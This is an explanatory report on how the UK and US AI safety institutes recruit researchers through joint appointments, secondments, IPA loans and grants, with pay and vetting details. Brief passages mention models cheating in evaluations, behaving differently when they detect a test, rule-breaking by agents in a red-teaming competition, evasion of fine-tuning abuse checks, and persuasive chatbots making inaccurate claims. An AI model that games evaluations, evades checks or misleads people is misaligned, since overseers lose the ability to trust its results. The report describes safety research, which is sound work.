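# How government AI safety institutes recruit researchers: joint appointments, secondments and fellowships

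## Why is it hard for governments to hire AI researchers?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Several countries have set one up since 2023, though some have dropped the word "safety" from the name. The institutes need people with skills that AI companies pay far more for, so they rely partly on professors who keep their university posts, staff on loan from other employers, and researchers on short contracts or fellowships.

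*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023) sets out three jobs for the first of these bodies, which are to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic research on AI safety, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. An evaluation systematically assesses what a system can do and how well its safeguards hold, for instance whether it would help a criminal break into a computer network. The institute is not a regulator, does not declare any system safe, and takes no responsibility for release decisions. The case for a public tester was that companies ran most of the tests on their own systems, outsiders could not verify the results, and some tests draw on national security knowledge that only governments have.

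The work is hard to do well without experience of frontier models, the most capable models of the day. The same paper warned that evaluators can underestimate a system's capabilities, and an institute that makes this mistake will give ministers false reassurance. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice from the UK institute's cyber and autonomous systems team, describes staff building simulated networks for models to attack, testing models before release (Claude Mythos Preview is the example given), and checking strange results, such as a model that cheats in its evaluation. Someone who has trained or studied frontier models is more likely to be able to tell a real limit from a badly designed test.

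The UK institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, announced in April 2023, which started with £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was later renamed the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is the title of its NIST home page. The centre makes voluntary agreements with AI developers, leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and assesses foreign systems such as GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released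 in June 2026. It does this with a small staff. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a study by the law and AI research institute LawAI of how the federal government could bring in AI specialists during a crisis, put the number at slightly over 20.

### The pay gap

Most offers for technical posts at the UK institute are between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of a base salary and a "technical allowance". The institute recruits for these posts outside the civil service's normal pay framework for digital and data jobs.

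| Level | Total salary | Base | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £40,850 | £24,150–£34,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £48,540 | £36,460–£46,460 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £63,165 | £41,835–£51,835 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £76,475 | £48,525–£58,525 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £76,475 | £68,525 |

At Level 7, the top level, the allowance adds 90% to base salary but does not increase the pension. According to AISI's *Careers*, the institute contributes 28.97% of base salary, which at Level 7 is about £22,150 a year. That is 15% of total pay, which is still a good pension. Staff who join on secondment may get different benefits.

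In December 2025, the US centre advertised for an AI research scientist at $120,579 to $195,200 (NIST, *Apply on USAJobs*). The upper figure is close to the most that the great majority of federal staff can earn. Their pay depends on grade and step, plus a supplement for the local labour market, but the total cannot exceed a fixed limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's salary table for its own staff, *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), lists that limit as $197,200 for 2026.

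Outside experts and consultants have a lower pay limit because it is based on the federal base pay table, which excludes the local supplement. LawAI put the limit at about $163,000 a year in 2025. The 2026 rate is $164,301, according to *Salary Table 2026-GS* (2026) from OPM, the federal personnel office.

The U.S. Code's *Hiring critical technical experts* section provides a narrow exception to these limits by letting the Secretary of Commerce set pay at NIST without regard to the usual scales. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §275*, a summary of the same law, the exception covers at most 15 people, and their basic pay cannot exceed the top rate allowed under the law that sets the vice president's salary. The power expires in August 2027. A bill described in Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would extend it through 2035.

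LawAI says that top researchers at frontier companies can earn seven or even eight figures a year. An institute could do good work without them, so ordinary research staff are a more useful comparison. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, new PhDs at AI companies frequently receive total compensation of twice the cap for most government workers, and senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. If the cap is the $197,200 limit, that is roughly $390,000 for a new PhD and about $1 million or more for a senior researcher. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) sets the rate for cabinet secretaries, the highest for senior federal officials, at $253,100.

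These ratios deserve some caution because the Federation did not publish the salaries behind them and was using the gap to argue for a new laboratory that could recruit outside federal pay rules. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* makes a similar claim, that federal pay is a fraction of what industry offers "even to median AI talent", but that group also has a policy to advance. Total compensation also includes shares, which can lose value. The ratios are for the US, and companies may well pay less in London, which would leave the UK institute with a smaller gap. Still, even if the Federation's ratios were too high by half, a new PhD would earn as much at a company as the US centre could normally pay its most senior scientist.

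LawAI thinks that employing hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive for a government, and probably impossible under existing pay ceilings. For a body of 20 people, the ceilings are a harder constraint than the expense. Paying each person $1 million would come to about $20 million a year, which a large state could afford.

### Obstacles other than pay

LawAI found that federal hiring routinely takes three to six months, even through routes that skip the ordinary competition. Experts it consulted said hiring teams are often understaffed, and LawAI doubts that many hiring managers know enough about AI to judge candidates quickly. Government screening also tends to favour advanced degrees and long CVs, but some capable independent safety researchers have only a bachelor's degree.

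Agencies can hire quickly when they make a push. The Department of Homeland Security hired roughly 50 people for an "AI Corps" in a 2024 sprint, although some later resigned or took the Trump administration's offer to leave. The US centre has also used direct-hire authority, which lets it skip the usual rating and ranking of applicants, because NIST has a "severe shortage of candidates", according to a notice reposted by Fresh Gov Jobs.

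The UK institute has shortened its own hiring process. Applicants for technical roles submit a CV and a short statement, then complete one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. The institute does not require the rigid answer formats common in civil service interviews. It can also fill some fixed-term posts without the usual open competition.

Sometimes an institute has no open jobs. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on September 30, 2026, listed six teams, none of which was hiring, so even a researcher willing to take the pay cut could not have joined as an employee that autumn. One team was still taking people through a temporary research associateship run by the National Academies.

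Security clearance adds more waiting. In the US, a Secret clearance takes several months on average. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Past drug use can disqualify a candidate at one agency and hardly matter at another. (LawAI was looking at emergencies, where a delay of months defeats the purpose. For a two-year post the same delay is a nuisance that some candidates will put up with and others, with a company offer in hand, will not.)

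British vetting depends on how long a person has lived in the country. Everyone at the UK institute needs a baseline check, and the institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for the next level, the counter-terrorist check. That check usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest level usually requires ten. Some roles don't need vetting beyond the baseline check, so a researcher who moves from San Francisco to London can start work in one of those. But part of the reason for testing AI inside government is access to sensitive national security knowledge, and vetting rules are most likely to keep newcomers out of work that involves it.

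Nationality rules are much stricter at the US centre than at the UK institute. The UK institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsors visas; only its non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. The US centre requires its employees to be US citizens. This rules out many candidates because, as LawAI notes, most people with PhD-level AI skills in the United States were born abroad. Some will have become citizens, so the rule does not exclude all of them, but those it does exclude have the skills the centre wants.

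The last obstacle is equity. Company researchers often hold shares or options, and conflict-of-interest rules can require them to sell or to stay out of decisions that affect the company.

### What the institutes offer instead

In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce called persuading leading researchers to join the government its hardest challenge and said, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission" (Computer Weekly, *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, 2023). It acknowledged that researchers also value the prestige of the leading AI companies and what they can learn there.

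Access to models matters in recruitment because it eases researchers' worry about falling behind. The UK institute promises staff ample computing power and access to several companies' frontier models before release. A researcher at a company may see that company's next model earlier and in more depth, but will rarely see a competitor's. However, this access depends on the companies. The US centre tests unreleased models under voluntary partnerships, so if a developer withdrew, researchers would have less reason to work there.

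The second attraction is influence. The UK institute advertises direct lines to the prime minister's office and work with the prime minister's AI adviser. The third is freedom from product work. Staff can pursue "research bets without product pressure", publish, and collaborate with outsiders. The Federation of American Scientists reports that many top industry researchers have been looking for university posts, at drastically lower salaries, to get more freedom in their research. This gives some support to the idea that researchers will give up income for freedom, but it applies only partly to a government institute, which cannot offer quite as much freedom as a university.

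Appeals to mission have persuaded some researchers to join. The Taskforce's early recruits included Jade Leung from OpenAI and Rumman Chowdhury, who had led a machine learning ethics team at Twitter, and AISI says it has hired technical experts from top industry and academic labs. These examples don't show how many people turned the institute down.

### Four ways to bring people in

The UK government planned from the beginning to borrow staff for its institute. In the 2023 paper that set the institute up, it thanked companies and civil society organisations for their interest in seconding people. NIST also offers guest researcher arrangements alongside ordinary federal jobs in *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

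Governments can avoid the limits of their pay scales by borrowing researchers, because the home employer may keep paying their normal salary. LawAI gives another reason for borrowing, which would apply even if governments matched company pay: AI changes so fast that the people with the most current knowledge are those working at the frontier, mostly outside government. Someone who left a company three years ago may not know how models are built now.

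The table sets out the four main arrangements in their usual form. Contracts vary, and the details differ between countries.

| Arrangement | Who employs the person | Who pays | How long | Expected to go back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint appointment: a university post and an institute post at the same time | The university, the institute or both | Usually shared, in line with working time | As agreed | The person never fully leaves the university |
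| Secondment: a loan of staff | The home employer | The home employer, the host or both | A set period; US loans from universities and nonprofits run for up to two years, with one extension of up to two more | Yes |
| Fixed-term post: a job with an end date | The institute | The institute | Until the date in the contract | No |
| Fellowship: a placement filled in rounds | Varies: the institute, the fellowship's organiser or a home employer | Often a third party | The term of the round | Depends on the scheme |

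The categories can overlap. A professor who takes unpaid leave to fill a fixed-term post is formally an ordinary employee of the institute but has a university job to return to.

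## How do professors divide their time between a university and the UK institute?

The Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the UK institute, chose Yarin Gal, who leads a machine learning group at Oxford, as its first research director. In its first progress report, the Taskforce (2023) announced that he would "retain his position as Associate Professor". A second Oxford academic, the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, took a similar post in 2024. Two Cambridge researchers, David Krueger and Shahar Avin, had narrower roles.

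The institute has not published the four professors' contracts or said how many days a week any of them worked there. Outsiders can only infer the likely terms from UK law, ordinary university practice and what the professors did publicly.

### How a joint appointment works

Professors commonly divide their time between a university and a government department in one of two ways. They can sign a part-time contract with each and become civil servants for part of the week. Or the university can remain the only employer and bill the department for a share of the salary, which makes the arrangement a part-time secondment. The institute has advertised at least one other technical post as full-time or part-time, with secondment as an option. The advert, which predates the institute's 2025 change of name and was reposted by Jobijoba, offered £105,000 to £135,000 for 12 to 24 months.

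The university and the institute agree on a fraction of full-time hours. Hours are harder to split than pay because both jobs have fixed busy periods. Lectures and exams fall in term, and tests of an unreleased model have to fit the developer's launch date.

The university also has to cover the teaching that the professor gives up. Suppose a professor on £100,000 goes half-time at the institute. The university saves or recovers £50,000, plus half of its pension and national insurance contributions, and can spend that on a temporary lecturer. The lecturer can take over a course fairly easily, but not the supervision of a PhD student in the third year of a project. Gal also held a college post, as Tutorial Fellow in Computer Science at Christ Church, according to the college's *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce*. He kept at least some of his teaching while he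 was research director, since the University of Oxford lists his course on uncertainty in deep learning for 2023–2024. Who paid for any cover is not public.

Who owns a professor's results depends on which job produced them. Under the Patents Act 1977, an invention that an employee makes in the course of normal duties generally belongs to the employer. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 sets a similar default for writing and software, though by custom universities usually let academics keep the copyright in their papers. The 1988 Act also gives the Crown the copyright in what its officers and servants produce on duty. The university and the institute could therefore both have a claim to the same code, such as a program that attacks a model's safeguards and also forms part of a student's thesis. A sensible contract would settle this in advance, perhaps by giving each side the right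 to use everything.

Professors have less freedom to publish in government than at a university, where they normally decide for themselves what to publish. Some of the institute's results depend on companies' unreleased models or on national security information, and the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for officials and government contractors to disclose certain information. AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* promises "opportunities to publish and collaborate externally", but not a right to publish.

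A professor who works part-time at the institute can keep supervising PhD students, who stay registered at the university. Funders usually award grants to the university, with the professor as the named leader, so a grant can continue if the funder accepts the professor's reduced hours. The University of Oxford's profile page *Christopher Summerfield* listed his research group, a Wellcome Trust Discovery Award and his institute directorship together.

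Government conflict-of-interest rules apply too. The Frontier AI Taskforce said that all its appointments would follow the department's normal conflicts policy, and that people leaving would be subject to the standard business appointment rules, which require former officials to get approval before taking some outside jobs. Those rules are a poor fit for professors, who have an outside job from the first day, so their conflicts have to be managed mainly through the conflicts policy.

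### Gal, Summerfield, Krueger and Avin

Gal started in September 2023 and founded the team that tests safeguards, the protections meant to stop people from misusing a model. AISI still listed him as a research director after it changed its name in February 2025, so he held the post for at least 17 months. The institute now calls him a former research director, and his Oxford group's page, OATML's *Yarin Gal*, lists him as an expert adviser. A recruitment notice, AISI's *Sub Team Lead*, describes the institute's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, as "advised by Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal".

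The leader of that red team, Xander Davies, is also an Oxford PhD student whom Gal supervises, according to MATS's *Xander Davies*. The two have written several papers together. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own data, and try to catch abuse by checking each training example or answer separately. In one paper, Davies, Gal and their co-authors showed that an attacker can get around such checks using only examples that look innocent. They also helped run a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to trick AI agents into breaking their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3%, and nearly every agent broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

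Summerfield's college, Wadham, announced his appointment on 23 January 2024 in *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute* (2024). Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, the third progress report of the body he chaired, gave Summerfield the job of leading work on societal impacts, or how AI systems affect their users and wider society. Like Gal, Summerfield was still on the institute's list of research directors after February 2025. His best-known work there is a study of political persuasion.

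Krueger, then an assistant professor at Cambridge, had a shorter and less formal role. He helped the Taskforce plan its research before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and by February 2024 he was going back to "academia and advocacy" after what Hogarth called "a brilliant six months". His title is unclear. The Taskforce announced only that he would be working with it, while CIFAR's *David Krueger* describes him as a former research director of the institute. He has since left Cambridge, and Mila's *David Scott Krueger* now lists him as an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal.

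Avin came on secondment from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk to run a grant programme. The centre reported that he would lead it with Summerfield, in partnership with the national research funder and the Alan Turing Institute. The government announced the programme at the Seoul AI summit on 22 May 2024, and it later funded 20 projects. The length of Avin's secondment and his hours are not public.

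Of the four, only Gal and Summerfield clearly held joint appointments.

### The persuasion study

Summerfield is one of two senior authors on a paper published in *Science* in December 2025. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) describes a large experiment on whether AI systems can change people's political opinions and what makes a chatbot persuasive. If persuasiveness depends on model size, the most persuasive systems would belong to the few companies able to build the largest models, whereas almost anyone could have one if it depends on training methods or instructions.

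They ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, talked with an AI model, and then rated the statements again. In the treatment group, the model was instructed to argue for a set position using one of eight randomly chosen strategies. The control group had no persuasive conversation. They measured the effect of persuasion as the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards. In total, they used 19 models and 707 political positions, and checked 466,769 factual claims the models made.

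A chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved opinion by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 for a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the chats' effect remained.

A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than its training did. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained the later one differently after the initial training. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This method made a small, freely available model as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. That matters for policy because people can run such a model on their own computers, where no company can enforce safeguards.

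Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared, added only about 0.4 points. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence had a much larger effect, raising persuasion from 8.3 points with a basic instruction to 10.6. But it also made the claims less accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% under other instructions to 62%. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, though. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly and its persuasiveness did not rise significantly. The models probably run short of true facts when they produce many claims.

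The team estimated that a system combining the best model, instructions and training would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. They estimated that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. These are big effects, but the participants were paid volunteers who talked with the model for nine minutes on average, and voters might give a campaign's chatbot much less time. The study also measured stated opinions, which are only indirect evidence of how people would vote.

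The shared post may have made this research possible. Five of the ten authors give the UK institute as an affiliation, and two of them, Summerfield and the lead author Kobi Hackenburg, also give Oxford. Hackenburg was a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). The UK institute had hired Summerfield to study this kind of question, and three more of its staff worked on the paper. The preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), acknowledges Isambard-AI, a national computing resource used in the experiments.

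But much of what the study needed was available without a shared post. Hackenburg had already written about AI persuasion with Helen Margetts of Oxford and with Ben Tappin, now at the London School of Economics. Both co-wrote the *Science* paper, and neither lists the institute as an affiliation. The Leverhulme Trust, a charity, supported Tappin. University researchers can also apply to use Isambard-AI. The leading models in the study were already on the market, so the researchers didn't need the institute's access to unreleased systems.

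Oxford and its partners could probably have run a smaller version of this study with an ordinary grant, but institute staff and a senior author inside government probably made it bigger and faster. We can't check this because nobody has compared the study with similar projects that had no shared post. Hackenburg's double affiliation may have mattered as much as Summerfield's, because it let a student who already knew the subject spend his time on it with government resources.

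A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found that AI was more persuasive than human experts in written conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues had suggested in the *Science* paper that this might happen, because a model can produce relevant information almost instantly.

### Working with academics who stay where they are

The institute also works with academics without giving them a post. AISI's *Academic Engagement* describes a programme in which researchers propose a project in 500 words, refine it with institute staff, and usually finish it in four to six months. The partners publish the results jointly or release their code and data, and the institute decides case by case whether to contribute money or computing power. Its partners in the United States have included Sergey Levine at Berkeley, on reducing deception by AI models, and Zico Kolter at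 Carnegie Mellon, on making models forget dangerous knowledge.

Four to six months is long enough to write one paper. It suits a well-defined question, such as whether a particular safeguard works, but is too short to build a team or follow a problem as models change.

Grants require even less of the academic's employer. The programme that Avin and Summerfield led had a budget of up to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. Its first round gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. That was £4 million at most, less than half the budget, and the plan was to develop the most promising projects further. Carl Macrae at Nottingham is working on how to investigate and learn from AI incidents. Adel Bibi and two Oxford colleagues are testing the safety of AI agents that send emails,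 make bank transactions and book travel, according to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*.

Researchers abroad can also receive grants. A separate UK government programme, the Alignment Project, funds researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, to study models that behave differently when they detect a test. The researchers will release their results as open-source tools, which the UK institute's testers can then use.

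A researcher at the institute's top salary level costs about £167,000 a year in pay and pension contributions, so the maximum seed grant of £200,000 would employ that person for a little over 14 months. The same grant might instead pay for a junior researcher and some of a professor's time, with the professor's university handling the recruitment. But the grant holder can't normally test a model before its release or see classified information, and won't be present when officials have to decide what a strange result means. An institute that relied on grants alone would still need someone on its staff who could judge the research it funded.

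### The case for and against shared posts

A well-known professor makes an institute look like a serious place to do research, which matters most when the institute is new. In June 2023 the department had one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience in the field. Hogarth used the research directors' names to recruit, telling readers who would "love to work with" them to apply. By its own count, the institute had 168 years of frontier AI experience among its staff by January 2024. That figure doesn't show why people joined. Some may have come for the professors, others for the directors hired from AI companies, and many for the work itself.

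The institute's access to students is easier to see, since Davies and Hackenburg were both doing doctorates at Oxford while they held important roles in its research. A student can join for several years at an age when the pay gap with industry is probably easier to accept. But universities generally expect to make a thesis public, so a student who spends a year on a classified problem could end up with nothing to submit. The institute can reduce this risk by giving students topics it is willing to publish from the start, such as the persuasion study, but then students help least with the secret work, which only a government can do. A student may also find it hard to complain about the institute when their supervisor has a senior role there.

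Rajkumar put his PhD on hold to join the department, but the professors don't have to interrupt their careers. Gal was an associate professor at Oxford when he joined, and Oxford now lists him as a full professor. This is only one case, but it shows that an Oxford academic can spend more than a year as a government research director without setting back their university career.

Holding both jobs could divide a professor's attention, but outsiders can't tell how serious a problem this was because no hours were published. OATML's publication list shows that Gal's group kept producing papers on subjects far from AI safety, such as distant planets and women's health. The group may have run well without much of his time, or it may have taken up a lot of time that the institute could have used. Of the three outside researchers the Taskforce brought in to help lead its research in 2023, only Gal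 was still there in February 2024. Krueger had returned to academia. Rumman Chowdhury, the former Twitter researcher, had stepped back as a research director, partly to concentrate on her other projects.

A part-time director can be useful if other people run the daily work. Gal and Summerfield shared the title of research director with Geoffrey Irving, whom the institute had recruited from Google DeepMind, and the red team has its own leader. A professor can choose problems, review results and recruit good people in two or three days a week, but running urgent tests of a new model on that schedule would be much harder. The arrangement therefore depends on enough full-time staff, and the institute had taken on only 23 technical researchers by February 2024.

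It is also hard to tell how much the publication restrictions disadvantage the professors. Gal and Summerfield were able to publish a good deal with institute staff, but a list of publications will always make the restrictions look mild because it leaves out any work they had to withhold.

Competing duties are a more serious objection, as the grant programme shows. It was led by Avin, a Cambridge secondee, and Summerfield, an Oxford professor. AISI's list of grant holders includes a Cambridge project shared with Anglia Ruskin University, and at least two projects were led from Oxford. Nothing suggests that Avin or Summerfield favoured anyone, and it would be strange if two of the country's strongest research universities had won nothing. But a losing applicant from another university might still wonder whether the process was fair. The standard remedy is recusal, in which people stand aside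 from decisions that affect their own employer. This works for a single grant, but it becomes awkward if the person running the programme has to stand aside from every decision involving Oxford.

Company ties can also create conflicts of interest, and a university post doesn't remove them. Summerfield had worked with DeepMind since it was a small start-up, and the institute tests models from leading AI companies. Gal advises a Japanese robotics firm and "numerous startups", though it isn't clear whether he did so while he was a research director. AI professors often have such ties, so an institute that refused everyone with them would lose many of the best candidates. It could instead publish each director's outside roles and the decisions that director stands aside from. Outsiders could then judge the conflicts without the institute having to release anything about the models it tests.

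## How does the US government borrow researchers from universities and nonprofits?

In the United States, a law fixes many of the terms for borrowing researchers, whereas the UK institute negotiates the terms of its shared posts with each university, and outsiders rarely see them. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 lets a federal agency borrow someone from a university, a nonprofit or another level of government, initially for up to two years. Congress designed it for exchanges between federal, state and local officials, but by 1975 most agencies were using it to bring in academics and nonprofit staff, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *IPA Agency and Candidate Guidebook* (2024). The Partnership is a nonprofit that ran an exchange programme under the act from 2021 to 2023.

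### Who can lend a researcher

*Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), allows any accredited US university or college to lend staff. Federally funded research and development centres, which do research under government sponsorship, can also lend staff. LawAI's examples include MITRE, which tests AI systems for security weaknesses.

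Nonprofits have to pass a narrower test. One of their main functions must be to provide advice, research, education or similar services to governments or universities "concerned with public management". LawAI thinks that Redwood Research and METR, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, would probably qualify, although the wording is an odd fit for an AI safety laboratory.

The borrowing agency decides whether a nonprofit qualifies. It asks for the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, its bylaws, a tax letter confirming its status, and evidence of the services it provides. Approval is permanent, and other agencies can rely on it, but an agency will consider a nonprofit only once there is a particular person to borrow. Companies can't lend staff under the act, although LawAI wants Congress to consider changing that. Independent researchers can't take part either, since they have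 no employer to lend them.

The researcher must have worked for the home employer for at least 90 days in a career position. The Office of Personnel Management's guidance to agencies, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, excludes students who work as research or teaching assistants and people in "similar temporary positions". That exclusion would make it hard to copy the UK institute's use of doctoral students such as Davies and Hackenburg. The guidance may also exclude some postdoctoral researchers on short contracts, who are often closest to the technical work.

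The US centre requires citizenship for "employment", but a professor on loan usually remains the university's employee. NIST does not say on its careers page whether the rule covers people on loan.

### Arranging the loan

A loan often begins when a manager already has someone in mind. Agencies don't advertise these placements on the federal jobs site and don't have to hold a competition. Managers can instead ask their contacts, write to a laboratory they admire, or post the opportunity on social media. This saves effort, but it favours researchers the managers already know.

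The manager writes a job description and gives the role a federal pay grade, even if the government won't be paying. The agency's leaders, budget office, personnel office and ethics officials then give preliminary consent. The Partnership advises managers not to commit to a candidate before they have this consent, because a later refusal would let down both the researcher and the university.

The two employers and the researcher then complete a written agreement, usually on a standard form, the OF-69. It covers the researcher's duties, the goals of the loan, each side's share of the cost, leave and benefits, and the conflict-of-interest laws that apply. The researcher signs first, then the university, then the hiring office. The form then goes to the personnel, finance and ethics offices in turn. There is only one copy, so a delay at any office delays the whole process.

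Researchers start work an average of three to six months after the paperwork begins, though it can take up to a year, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*. The Partnership has experience running these placements, but it doesn't say how many cases its average is based on.

OPM is more optimistic and calls it a myth that the loans are cumbersome, since agencies can arrange them without its approval. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found them relatively easy to administer and a quick way to meet a need, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. A loan may well involve less work than ordinary competitive hiring. But LawAI found that other federal hiring routes that skip the competition also take three to six months, so a loan doesn't seem to save much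 time over those.

Negotiation probably accounts for only a small part of the wait. LawAI thinks that agreeing terms with a new lending institution could take days or a couple of weeks, and less if the two sides have worked together before. If so, an agency could shorten the process by having its own offices review the form faster.

The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a federal team that tests whether government programmes work, has borrowed evaluators and data scientists from dozens of universities and nonprofits. Its *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Toolkit* (2024) describes how it made the process routine. The office sends each lending institution a mostly completed form and publishes the maximum it will reimburse with each opening. It says this lets it fill highly technical posts quickly, but gives no figures for how long filling them takes.

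Universities also need time to prepare for a loan. The Partnership suggests that professors plan teaching cover for several semesters before and after it. One expert told LawAI that academics can struggle to persuade their universities to release them even in ordinary times.

### What a borrowed researcher can do

Most borrowed researchers come on a "detail", which means they remain employees of their university or nonprofit and stay on its payroll. An agency can instead give a researcher a temporary federal appointment, which makes them a federal employee for the length of the loan. Their federal pay normally starts at the bottom of the grade.

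A detail is the better way around federal pay limits. If the agency gives a professor duties specific to the project, the university keeps paying the professor's usual salary and the agency can reimburse some or all of it. If the agency puts the professor in an established federal job whose minimum pay is higher than the university salary, the agency has to pay the difference.

The work can be full-time, part-time or as needed. People on loan to the Office of Evaluation Sciences have spent from 5% to 100% of their time there. A professor could therefore spend one day a week at the US centre during term and work there full-time in summer, if both employers agreed.

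Borrowed researchers can lead a project, assign work and set deadlines, but they can't give federal employees annual performance ratings, discipline them or reward them. Federal Times' *Why aren't more agencies using the personnel mobility program* (2022) reported that GAO asked OPM to explain this limit more clearly and that OPM agreed to update its guidance. OPM applies the limit both to people on federal appointments and to those on details. The Partnership suggests that people on appointments have more freedom, but OPM's guidance should take precedence.

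The limit is mostly an inconvenience for the US centre. A professor could design a test of a model's hacking skills and direct the people running it, while a permanent manager wrote those people's appraisals. The limit would be a bigger problem if most of the centre's staff were borrowed, because the few federal employees would have to do all the managing.

The conflict-of-interest laws are more demanding. Researchers on loan have to follow most of the ones that apply to federal staff, even if they never become federal employees. Without a waiver, they can't take part in decisions that affect their university's finances, so a professor can't recommend their own department for a grant. They can continue to lead an existing federal grant at the university, but a co-investigator outside the government has to sign for it.

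Many AI professors consult for companies and may have to stop while they work for the government. OPM lets agencies help replace the lost income by counting some of it as part of a professor's academic pay. The professor must still disclose any conflict of interest that the consulting creates.

Some restrictions last after the loan ends. Researchers who worked on a specific matter involving particular parties can never represent someone else before the government on that matter. If a test of a company's model counts as such a matter, a researcher who ran the test could not later represent the company before the government about it.

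The best-paid researchers also have to wait a year before representing anyone to their former agency. The rule covers people whose total pay is at least 86.5% of the second-highest rate on the pay table for senior officials. That rate is $228,000 in 2026, so the threshold is about $197,200. A professor who goes back to teaching might hardly notice the restriction, but one who hopes to advise AI companies on their dealings with the US centre would notice it.

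### How a loan ends

A loan can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it once for up to two more if the university agrees. After four continuous years, the researcher has to return to the home employer for at least 12 months before another loan. Time on loan still counts as continuous if it is interrupted by a break of 60 days or less.

Either employer can end the loan at any time, with 30 days' notice and written reasons where possible. It ends automatically if the researcher leaves the home employer. A professor who changed universities during the loan would need a new agreement, and the agency might have to wait months for it.

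The university's right to recall its staff matters most in a crisis. LawAI points out that an AI emergency would also make experts more valuable to their own employers, so a university or research centre might want them back just when the government needed them.

OPM tells agencies to write into the agreement that the researcher can go back to the same job, or to one with comparable pay, duties and seniority. That makes a loan much less risky for a professor than resigning to take a government job. But an agency isn't supposed to offer permanent jobs to people on loan or use loans to help them change careers, so the US centre can't treat a loan as a trial period for someone it hopes to keep.

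### Who pays

An agency can pay all, some or none of the cost of borrowing a researcher. Under OPM's rule, the employer that benefits more should pay more, unless it can't afford to. The Partnership says people usually assume the employer asking for the loan benefits more. In practice the two sides negotiate, and an agency manager with a small budget can ask the university to contribute more for the sake of the professor's development.

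In an invented example, a professor costs a university $312,000 a year in salary and benefits. The US centre agrees to pay $200,000 of this, and the university pays the other $112,000. Over a two-year assignment, the centre pays $400,000 and the university pays $224,000. The professor's pay stays the same.

A foundation could reimburse the university for its $112,000 a year, or for the full $312,000. The university could also pay the full amount itself, as it might if the professor were on sabbatical.

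| Arrangement | Centre pays over two years | University pays | Foundation pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre and university share the cost | $400,000 | $224,000 | $0 |
| Foundation reimburses the university's share | $400,000 | $0 | $224,000 |
| Foundation reimburses the full cost | $0 | $0 | $624,000 |
| University pays for a sabbatical | $0 | $624,000 | $0 |

Under the first arrangement, the university spends $112,000 a year on someone who is not there to teach. It can spend the centre's $200,000 on a replacement, and may gain something from the professor's experience in government. If a foundation covers the remaining $112,000, the university can spend the full $312,000 on teaching and research while the professor is away. This makes it much easier for a department head to agree.

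The centre also gets a good deal, because a professor with a $312,000 package costs it roughly as much as a senior member of its own staff. Its $200,000 covers the professor's salary and part of the benefits, while a federal employee at the pay limit would cost $197,200 before benefits.

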